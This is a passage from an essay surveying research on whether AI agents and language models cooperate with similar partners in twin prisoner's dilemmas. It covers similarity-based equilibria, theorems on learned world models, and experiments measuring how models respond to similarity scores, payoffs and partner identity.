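Zhang and colleagues' agent has something like a model of its partner, but they found mostly a rough estimate of skill in it. The model probably doesn't estimate how the partner's move depends on the agent's. The network predicts the next state given the agent's action, which is the right form for the two forecasts that EDT compares, a and b. But the training partners were frozen policies that made their own random draws, so a equals b and r is 0 once the history of the game is known. An agent can learn a lot about its partners from such data without learning how their moves might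 depend on its own.

### One number for how different two policies are

In the prisoner's dilemma, a habit of cooperating carries over to new partners too easily. "Cooperate" is a single labelled move, so it doesn't rely on a private convention that a new partner could misread, and an agent with this habit will cooperate with strangers who defect. To avoid this, the agent needs some way to tell copies from strangers.

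The policies in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* cooperate when a difference score is at or below a cutoff. In the main example, the score is the gap between the two policies' cutoffs plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If the cutoffs are 0.5 and 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the first policy cooperates when its error is at most 0.25 and the second when its error is at most 0.5. They therefore cooperate with probabilities 0.25 and 0.5.

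Now suppose both principals pick a cutoff of 1. The gap is 0 and the error never exceeds 1, so both policies always cooperate. If one principal lowers its cutoff by a small amount d, two things change:

- Its own policy faces a lower cutoff and a wider gap, so it cooperates less often by 2d.
- The partner's cutoff stays at 1 but the gap has widened, so the partner cooperates less often by d.

If cooperating costs 1 and the partner's cooperation brings g, lowering the cutoff saves the principal 2d and loses it gd, so the principal gains only if g is below 2. In the twin game, where g is 2, the principal breaks even, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, though a fragile one. If g is 3, any cut in the cutoff loses money. The arithmetic is the same as for the entangled players discussed earlier, with k equal to one half, because the partner's cooperation changes by half as much as the agent's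 own.

The score allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. When g is at least 2, any shared cutoff between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium. At a cutoff of 0.3, for example, both policies cooperate 30% of the time. Any pair of cutoffs at or below 0 is also an equilibrium, in which both policies always defect. Larger errors don't by themselves reduce cooperation, since doubling both the errors and the cutoffs leaves every probability unchanged. But if the errors have no upper limit, full cooperation is not an equilibrium, because only a policy that ignored the score could cooperate every time, and its opponent would do better to defect.

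The paper also proves a *folk theorem*, a result that a wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. An outcome is an equilibrium under some difference score exactly when each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever its opponent did. That guaranteed payoff is 0 in the twin game. The proof uses two policies and a score that is 0 when they meet and 1 when either faces anything else. Each policy plays its part in the desired outcome when the score is 0 and punishes its opponent when the score is 1, so a principal that submits a different policy gets no more than its guaranteed payoff.

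The theorem covers some odd outcomes. With the right score, one player can always cooperate while the other cooperates two times in three, for payoffs of 1/3 and 4/3. But such a score hardly measures similarity, because it has to rate two different policies as alike and one of them as unlike its own copy. The paper adds a second theorem with stricter conditions, which the twin game can meet. The score must treat both players the same way and be lowest for copies, and large differences must carry little information. Under these conditions, the best equilibrium, if there is one, gives both players the same payoff.

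The score must also depend on the policies themselves. If policies could see only labels that the principals chose freely, a principal could copy the cooperators' label and defect, so both players would always defect in every equilibrium.

### Networks that learn to use the score

The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of cooperation. They made the moves complicated, so that a network cooperates to the extent that its outputs match one target function and defects to the extent that they match another. Full cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 5. Two full cooperators get −1 each, and two full defectors get −5 each. The networks took turns training, each improving its own payoff while the other's weights stayed fixed.

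Training one network while its partner's weights stay fixed leads to defection in the ordinary twin game. Here, the partner's behaviour still responds to the score, so a network that drifts towards defecting can lose some of its partner's cooperation.

All 26 runs from random starting weights ended at or near mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents raises a network's payoff only if the opponent already does the same, and a random network doesn't. Each network therefore did best by defecting, which made defection the best response for the other network too.

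The researchers got around this by first training each network separately to do well both against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Training against an exact copy scores the whole policy against itself, so it uses the joint gradient. In all 28 runs, the resulting network cooperated when the difference was small and moved towards defecting as it grew. After the networks trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs were still cooperating to some extent. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

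The two networks in each pair started from different random weights and had not played each other during the first stage. Unlike the Hanabi networks, they cooperated almost fully when paired, probably partly because both had learned the same two target functions and so did not depend on conventions that only one of them had learned. This is the paper's only test on separately trained opponents, and all of them were trained by the same method. Much of the cooperation disappeared quickly once the networks began to train against each other.

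The researchers warn that practice against random networks may not prepare a policy for opponents trained to defect, and that the policy may cooperate with others too different from itself. They also tried LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its own update affects the other's learning. LOLA sometimes found similar policies without the first stage, but its success depended on the random seed.

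Like the score-reading agent, these networks track similarity without deliberating about it. They respond to the difference score, but they take no payoffs as input and compare no forecasts. One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong in a new game. A policy always cooperates at a difference of 0, and its chance of cooperating falls in a straight line to zero at a difference of a. (This a is a distance, not EDT's probability.) Such a policy is in equilibrium with its copy if

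1 + aK/ε ≤ g,

where ε is the largest possible error and K is the range over which the score compares the two policies. With K = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and a = 0.75, the left side is 2.5. The policy is therefore stable when the gift is 3. If the gift drops to 2, a principal can gain by submitting a slightly less cooperative policy, but the original policy goes on cooperating exactly as before.

An agent that cooperates because its choice is evidence about its partner's should carry that reasoning over to other games, for instance by leaving the thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem. The paper reviews four tests of whether people's choices in the two games are correlated. Two found a strong correlation and two found none. The nearest comparison among language models is Kimi K2.6. Training it on twin games also changed its answers to questions about predictors, but in favour of CDT.

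### Does broad competence require a model?

So far, the policies that coped with more partners or environments had trained on more of them or received extra information. Two theorems suggest that an agent able to cope with enough variety must have learned a model of its surroundings.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent that makes a single decision. Its payoff depends on that decision and on a set of variables linked by cause and effect. An experimenter can force a variable to take a certain value, remap its values, or make such changes with chosen probabilities. The agent learns which change has occurred and must choose well without further training. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment, and who must allow for the treatment's effects on diseases and symptoms.

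If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the full causal structure, and the probabilities, of everything that affects its payoff. If it falls short of the optimum by at most δ, the causal model recovered from its choices is approximate, and the error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. To recover the model, an observer gradually varies the probability of a change until the agent's decision flips. Each flip gives an equation for the unknown probabilities.

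The theorem holds for almost all environments that meet two assumptions. The decision must not causally affect the variables that determine the payoff, and the best decision must depend on how those variables are distributed. Richens and Everitt expect the first assumption can be dropped. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended the theorem to sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

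Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and keep the environment fixed. Each goal has up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action leads from one state to another never changes.

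An observer can then estimate P by offering the agent pairs of incompatible goals and noting which it pursues. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of up to 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of up to 501. In experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

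A second theorem in the 2025 paper, more relevant to one-shot games, shows that an agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action needs no model of this kind, even if it is optimal. So in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a wide range of goals may not force an agent to learn a model, but a wide range of changes to the situation still could, because the 2024 theorem covers single decisions.

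Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. A lookup table of every right answer would also encode a model. So even a version of these theorems for twins would not show that the agent has an explicit model of dependence.

### When the environment depends on the agent's policy

Neither theorem applies to the twin game. The 2025 theorem requires fixed probabilities for what follows each action, but in the twin game those probabilities change with the agent's policy. The 2024 theorem's first assumption holds, because an agent's choice has no causal effect on its twin's. Its second assumption, that the best decision depends on the probabilities in the environment, fails. Richens and Everitt evaluate decisions as causal decision theory does, so defecting is best whatever the probabilities of the partner's moves, and the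 theorem implies nothing about what a twin must know.

A different way of scoring the agent gives a more interesting result. Suppose the partner is a copy with probability s, which the agent has learned in training and an observer wants to find out. Otherwise the partner moves independently. Score the agent by what its policy earns when any copy follows the same policy. The observer now announces that, with probability λ, a machine playing a recorded move has replaced the partner. The partner is then a copy with probability (1 − λ)s, so cooperating is better when

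2(1 − λ)s > 1.

If the agent switches to defecting at λ = 0.375, the observer can work out that s is 0.8. The habitual agent never switches, so it does worse than it could whenever λ is above 0.375. So in this game, an agent can do well after every announcement only if its policy encodes how often its partner is a copy.

This calculation covers one game with one unknown, and the general claim remains unproved. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in another direction, to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies environments that depend on the agent's policy, but it tests agents designed for such environments and does not prove what every successful agent must have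 learned.

A general proof would be difficult, partly because it would have to specify what the recovered model represents. If the agent is part of the universe it predicts, as it is for Meulemans and colleagues, a complete model would have to include the agent and its learning. The proof would also need a set of changes varied enough to distinguish agents that treat their moves as evidence about the partner from agents that believe their moves influence the partner.

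Both theorems also require an agreed standard of good performance, but the decision theories have different standards. By CDT's standard, an agent that always defects performs perfectly in every version of the twin game and needs no model of its partner. The argument that broad competence requires a model of dependence applies only if we judge a policy by what it earns when the agent's copies follow it too.

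## What language models do when told how similar their partner is

An experimenter can tell a language model in one sentence how two players' choices are linked, then change the sentence and see whether the model's move changes. A trained policy has to learn the link from experience or read it from a special input. Language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a second, less reliable kind of evidence about why they cooperate.

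Current models almost always defect when nobody mentions similarity. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models four one-shot social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. The recent models defected, usually in every trial. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed nothing in about 80% of the public goods games. Apart from a few answers by one Gemini model, none of the written reasoning mentioned trust or the common good. So if recent models cooperate when told their partner is similar, general generosity is unlikely to be the reason.

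### Nine models and one percentage

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma along with a similarity score. They told the models that the score measured how similarly the two agents reason and reach conclusions when facing the same strategic problem, that each agent was trying to maximise its own points, and that both could see the score. The players chose simultaneously, each giving a probability for each move. The researchers collected ten answers from each model at each score from 0 to 100% in steps of 10.

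| Model | Behaviour as the score rises from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switch sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Move to full cooperation over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from full defection to full cooperation |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at a score of 80%, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
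| GPT-4o | Mixes the two moves at every score and cooperates slightly more as it rises |

The six models in the first three rows all defected at 0% and reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

The prompt took several attempts to word. The first version said only that the model was a certain percentage similar to its opponent, and the models understood this in at least three ways. Some took it to mean a general similarity in style or values, others the chance that the two answers were correlated, and others the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution.

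### An equilibrium that switches at one half

To describe what the models were doing, Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium*. Suppose everyone in a symmetric game follows the same strategy and one player considers switching to another. Instead of assuming that nobody else will switch, as in a Nash equilibrium, the player assumes that each of the others will make the same switch with probability β and otherwise keep the old strategy. The old strategy is a similarity equilibrium if, on that assumption, no switch would increase the player's expected payoff.

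In the twin game there are two starting points to check:

- If both players defect, each gets 0. A player that switches to cooperating gets 1 with probability β and −1 otherwise, or 2β − 1 on average. Switching pays when β is above 1/2.
- If both cooperate, each gets 1. A player that switches to defecting gets 0 with probability β and 2 otherwise, or 2(1 − β) on average. Switching pays when β is below 1/2.

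The only similarity equilibrium is therefore mutual cooperation when β is above one half and mutual defection when β is below it. This matches the earlier condition 2r > 1, with β in place of r. At exactly one half, any shared probability of cooperating is an equilibrium. Setting β to 0 gives the Nash equilibrium, and setting it to 1 gives the best outcome the players can reach by all doing the same thing.

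Kundu and colleagues mention another way to understand the two extremes. A group of exact copies resembles a single agent that faces the same choice several times and never remembers having faced it before. Under EDT, the agent considers changing its plan for every occasion at once, while under CDT it considers changing only what it does on the present one.

A similarity equilibrium does not always exist. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 2, a loss −2 and a tie 1, no strategy is a similarity equilibrium for any β strictly between 0 and 1. If both players choose rock, switching to paper is worth 2 − β, which is more than the 1 they get from tying. If both play a mixture, some single move does better than that mixture. Kundu and colleagues offer the equilibrium as a description of how language models behave, and acknowledge that a CDT agent would have no reason to accept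 it.

### Whether the models take the payoffs into account

A sharp switch at 60% could come from a fixed cutoff like the score-reading agent's, which would not change with the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the gift from 2 to 5 and then to 10, which lowers the theoretical threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once the score reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. When they instead multiplied every payoff by 3 or by 10, which leaves the threshold at 0.5, the models' behaviour barely changed. Both responses are correct, and they are the study's best evidence that some models combine the score with the payoffs.

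Claude Haiku also began cooperating at lower scores, but still stopped when the score approached 100%. GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting. When the prompt gave only each player's ranking of the four outcomes, the models usually filled in the standard numerical payoffs and reasoned from those.

The calculation was less reliable with three players. In Kundu and colleagues' public goods game, each player may put 1 unit into a pool, which is multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. Each contribution returns 0.5 to every player, so a contributor loses 0.5 on its own unit and gains 0.5 from each other player who contributes. If each of the others joins in with probability β, contributing is worthwhile when 2 × 0.5β > 0.5, so the threshold is again one half. But only Gemini contributed at high rates at scores of 60% and above. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, Gemma contributed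 only at a score of 100%, and Claude Haiku did not contribute at all.

Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models were put off by the low chance that both others would contribute, which is 25% when each contributes with probability one half. The models may have reasoned this way, but it is a mistake in this game, because the contributions add up and so only the expected number of contributors matters.

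Wording also affected whether some models cooperated. When the prompt said how different the partner was instead of how similar ("30% different" rather than "70% similar"), Gemini behaved as before, Gemma cooperated only with a partner that was 0% different, and Claude Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. An agent that estimated r from the description would respond the same way to both phrasings.

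### What the models write

Kundu and colleagues had another language model check each piece of written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration for every model in every condition, while concern for total welfare was almost absent. As the score rose, arguments resembling Hofstadter's superrationality became steadily more common, appearing in up to 96% of the answers. The models also went from describing the partner as independent to describing it as correlated with them, and finally as predictable.

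This pattern counts against altruism as the explanation. It fits an agent that acts to gain points for itself and treats its choice as evidence about its partner's.

The models most often assumed that the partner would copy their move with a probability equal to the similarity score and would otherwise play its own rational strategy, usually defection. Qwen calculated from this that cooperating is worthwhile when the score is above 50%, and it defected at 40%. Gemini reached the same threshold without assuming anything about what an independent partner would do, which is correct because an independent partner's move adds the same amount to the payoffs for cooperating and defecting.

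In a few answers, the models assumed that a partner that did not match them would do the opposite. Claude Haiku appears to have done this at a score of 80%, when it calculated that cooperating was worth 0.2 more than defecting. Under this assumption, the score is the matching probability q, and cooperating is better when q is above 75%. The assumption was clearer in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. Gemma always drove straight on at a similarity of 0%. The models reasoned in such cases that a completely different partner would not make the same move. But in the formal model, a score of 0 means that the partner's move is unrelated, not opposite.

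At a score of 100%, GPT 5.4 mini agreed that both players would reason the same way. It then argued that defecting is better whatever the other player does, concluded that both would defect, and defected. Claude Haiku wrote much the same at 100%. Like Scott Buresh, both models used the similarity only to predict what the other player would do. Claude Haiku's odd decline in cooperation may come from a change of argument. At 80%, it could use the score as a probability in a calculation, while a score of 100% perhaps led it to apply the textbook argument about two identical rational players.

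Some answers don't make clear whether a model sees its move as evidence of its partner's move or as an influence on it. In one answer, Gemma proposed to "leverage the similarity of our reasoning to increase the probability" of cooperation by the partner. Gemma had been told that the choices were simultaneous, so it had the information it needed to rule out influence. But its wording is consistent with either a belief in influence or a loose description of evidence.

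### Whether the written reasoning causes the choice

The reason a model gives for its move may not be what caused the move. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) cite two studies by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which they summarize as finding that models' explanations have low precision and that their step-by-step reasoning is not faithful to their final decisions. The count of justifications therefore shows which arguments accompany cooperation, not whether they cause it.

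Coherence between an agent's beliefs and moves also does not settle whether it uses an explicit model, because an agent that followed a good rule of thumb and explained it well would look coherent too. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) reports that language models can choose best responses that fit their beliefs about their opponents, but that as games become more complex, they replace explicit reasoning about what the other player thinks with rules of thumb particular to each model.

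Kundu and colleagues provide more informative evidence by running Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort. At the lowest level, it gave its decision without any written reasoning. The overall pattern was much the same at every level, so written reasoning is unnecessary for the basic response to the similarity score, at least in this model. But the switch from defection to cooperation was sharpest at high effort, where Gemini defected below 50% and cooperated above it, as the theory recommends. Reasoning may help mainly near the threshold, where the two options are close and a rough sense of the answer is not enough.

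The same model sometimes reached opposite decisions from the same prompt and gave a different argument for each. At a score of 50%, Kimi correctly found that the two moves were equally good. In one answer it then cooperated because similarity made mutual cooperation attainable, and in another it defected because defecting was safer if the score was slightly wrong. Either the argument determined the move, or an early leaning towards one move determined both the argument and the move.

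Researchers could separate these possibilities by editing the model's reasoning partway through and letting it continue. At a score of 60%, cooperating is better than defecting by 0.2 if a partner that does not copy the model plays independently, and worse by 0.6 if such a partner does the opposite. If the choice depends on this calculation, changing only the first assumption to the second should make the model switch from cooperating to defecting. If it still cooperates, its reasoning was probably a justification for a choice already made.

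### What models think about decision theory

Researchers can also study the reasoning by asking models which choices they endorse. In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper and others released a dataset of multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test understanding, and others ask for the model's own view, such as whether exact copies should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if one chooses first and the other does not see the choice.

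More capable models tend to give answers closer to EDT. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend, and Kundu and colleagues quote a similar finding from Anthropic's 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, future models may be more likely than current ones to cooperate with agents like themselves, though the Kimi K2.6 study shows that further training can move a model's answers away from EDT.

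A high EDT score is better evidence that a model rejects CDT than that it prefers EDT to FDT. Emery Cooper, one of the dataset's creators, went through 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. Cooper thinks that on 13 of them, EDT, FDT and an *updateless* form of EDT, which chooses a policy without first updating on what it observes, all give the same answer, so Opus did not fully agree with any of them. Ordinary EDT differs from both of the other theories on only two of the 17.

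One of the 13 questions resembles the smoking lesion. According to Cooper, both FDT and EDT with the tickle defence recommend the equivalent of smoking there, but Opus chose the equivalent of abstaining. It seems to have followed the correlation even though a defender of EDT would say the agent's self-knowledge has removed it.

Cooper left out 16 more answers because a model can give the "CDT" answer to those questions for reasons unrelated to CDT. In one example, reproduced in *Opus 4.7 Part 1 The Model Card*, an AI assistant notices that a training program will make an agent act more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who accepts EDT could also think that no warning is required.

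A model may also endorse cooperating with copies but fail to recognize that its partner is one, or recognize this and apply the wrong threshold.

### The same model or the same reasoning

In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026) studied seven leading models across more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose policy was correlated with theirs as with a correlated copy. They were therefore acting on an inference about correlation rather than recognising themselves. If they had been favouring their own kind, the partner's name would have mattered more than whether its choice was linked to theirs.

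This is how an EDT agent should behave, and it is hard to explain as loyalty to one's own model. The models still varied a good deal. Telling them to be "rational" moved different model families in opposite directions, perhaps because CDT and EDT are both theories of what rationality requires.

Results are much less orderly when a model is told only its partner's name. Long and Teplica had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed leaves the giver 0.2 points worse off and the partner 0.8 points better off, so in a single round a self-interested EDT agent should contribute if r is above 1/4. The prompt described the partner either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. In the first two studies the name was false,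 because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

The table shows how much the average contribution changed when the prompt used the model's own name. Both players had the same instruction, either to pursue the common good or to maximise their own points.

| Model | Common good, first study | Own points, first study | Common good, second study | Own points, second study |
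|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The increases among self-interested players in the first study are what one would expect if the players saw their choices as linked. Such a link would not explain the decreases among players pursuing the common good, because it gives them no reason to contribute less. Long and Teplica suggest that those models may have become wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

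In the second study, the researchers reworded the prompt, stopped reminding the models of the partner's name each round, and no longer asked for reasoning. Most of the effect disappeared. They made all three changes together, so it is impossible to tell from the results which one mattered. The reminders may have had an effect of their own, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on them and in one game counted seven reminders.

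In a third study, four real copies of a model played each game. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 more points per round when it knew its partners' identity and was told to pursue the common good, but knowing their identity made no significant difference when it was told to maximise its own points. Across all three studies, many of the differences were not statistically significant. The models also seldom mentioned playing against themselves, and repeated rounds give players reasons to cooperate that are absent from a twin prisoner's dilemma. The partner's name clearly affected some of the models, but there is little sign that they inferred from it that their choices were correlated with their partner's.

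### When copies need to differ

Knowing that a partner runs the same model should help more in some games than in others. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told each of thirteen models that its partner was running the same model, and gave them one-shot games without communication. They scored each result on a scale where −1 was the worst joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome.

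In the prisoner's dilemma, most of the eleven smaller open-weight models scored between 0.2 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the study's two larger commercial models, also fell well short of full cooperation, scoring about 0.5 to 0.6 in this and two other kinds of game. These scores are above the near-total defection that Tewolde and colleagues found. But Sinishaw and colleagues told every model about the shared identity, so they had no comparison group. Some of the smaller models may simply mix their moves, as GPT-4o does.

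The models did worst in games that reward players for choosing differently. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. Suppose two copies each earn 1 if their moves differ and nothing if they match. If both follow the same argument to the same move, they get nothing. If each instead independently picks the first move with probability p, their moves differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

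GPT-5.6 Luna nevertheless scored at least 0.86 in these games. Two copies with identical inputs could not do that reliably, so the model was probably using a difference between the players' prompts, such as which one was Player 1 or how their payoffs were arranged. A shared procedure can include a rule like "Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 takes the second". The moves of two copies can be logically dependent without being the same, so an agent that understands the dependence can use it to differ as well as to match. The smaller models seem to have assumed that the moves would match, or to have matched because the copies favored the same option.

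Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the smaller models in games between two teams of two or three copies each. Most scores in these games fell below the Nash benchmark once each player had three options.

### Scores that measure nothing

In all these experiments, the models responded to a description of their partner. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models can also track real similarity by telling them where the similarity score supposedly came from. The sources included moral dilemmas, personality tests, expert-level exam questions and the similarity game itself. Two sources were pure noise. An outside process tossed coins or rolled dice for each agent, ignored anything the agent said, and reported how often the two sequences matched.

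The source made little difference. Most models treated a score from a personality test much like one from decision-theory questions, although the prompt urged them to think hard about its relevance. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated more as the noise score rose. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the coin and dice scores carried no information, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score reached 100%. (A perfect match over a hundred fair coin tosses is so unlikely that a model might reasonably doubt the description. But it would still be poor evidence about how the partner chooses.)

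One possible defense of Gemini is that its partner could be a copy that responds to the score in the same way. The two moves would then be linked whatever the score is, and Gemini should cooperate at low scores as well as high ones. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt mentioned that a score existed but was unavailable, so the suggestion of similarity alone seems to have been enough to make them cooperate.

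Gemini therefore adjusts correctly when the payoffs change, which the score-reading agent cannot do. But like that agent, it keeps using the score after the score's meaning has changed, so it may calculate correctly from a value of r that has nothing to do with the partner.

The models were not much better at measuring similarity for themselves. Kundu and colleagues had five models answer the same questions and calculated how often each pair agreed. They also showed each model another's answers and reasoning and asked how similar the two were. Agreement on the expert-level exam was so low that models shown the rates almost always defected. Their average payoff was 0.02 on the twin game's scale, where mutual cooperation scores 1. When they judged similarity from the answers and reasoning on the same exam, they rated one another as highly alike and averaged 0.62.

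The higher payoff does not make the judgement more accurate. GPT 5.4 mini was among the five, and it had defected at every score in the first experiment. A model that rates itself similar to GPT 5.4 mini and cooperates for that reason can expect to lose 1 while its partner gains 2. Agreement on exam questions is also a poor guide, since two agents may know different facts and still reason about games alike. The most relevant evidence is how the partner plays the game at different scores, and the models gave it only slightly more weight than the other sources.

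Evidence on whether models recognise their own writing supports the same conclusion. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that models systematically fail to identify text they produced. Earlier results that Long and Teplica review are mixed. In one study, models could tell their own summaries from those of other models and people. In another, they tended to pick the best answer as their own, whoever had written it. A model that can't recognise its own writing could work out what to do against a copy and still not know when it had met one.

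Telling a model how similar its partner is does not always help it coordinate. In the coordination games described in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), researchers told models that the other player was a copy or a person. This changed the models' beliefs about the other player but had little effect on how well they coordinated.

A model that tracks real dependence should cooperate more with partners whose choices actually vary with its own, even when it isn't given a similarity score. The 2026 experiments by Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues come closer to testing this, because their agents had to infer similarity from records of their partners' play.
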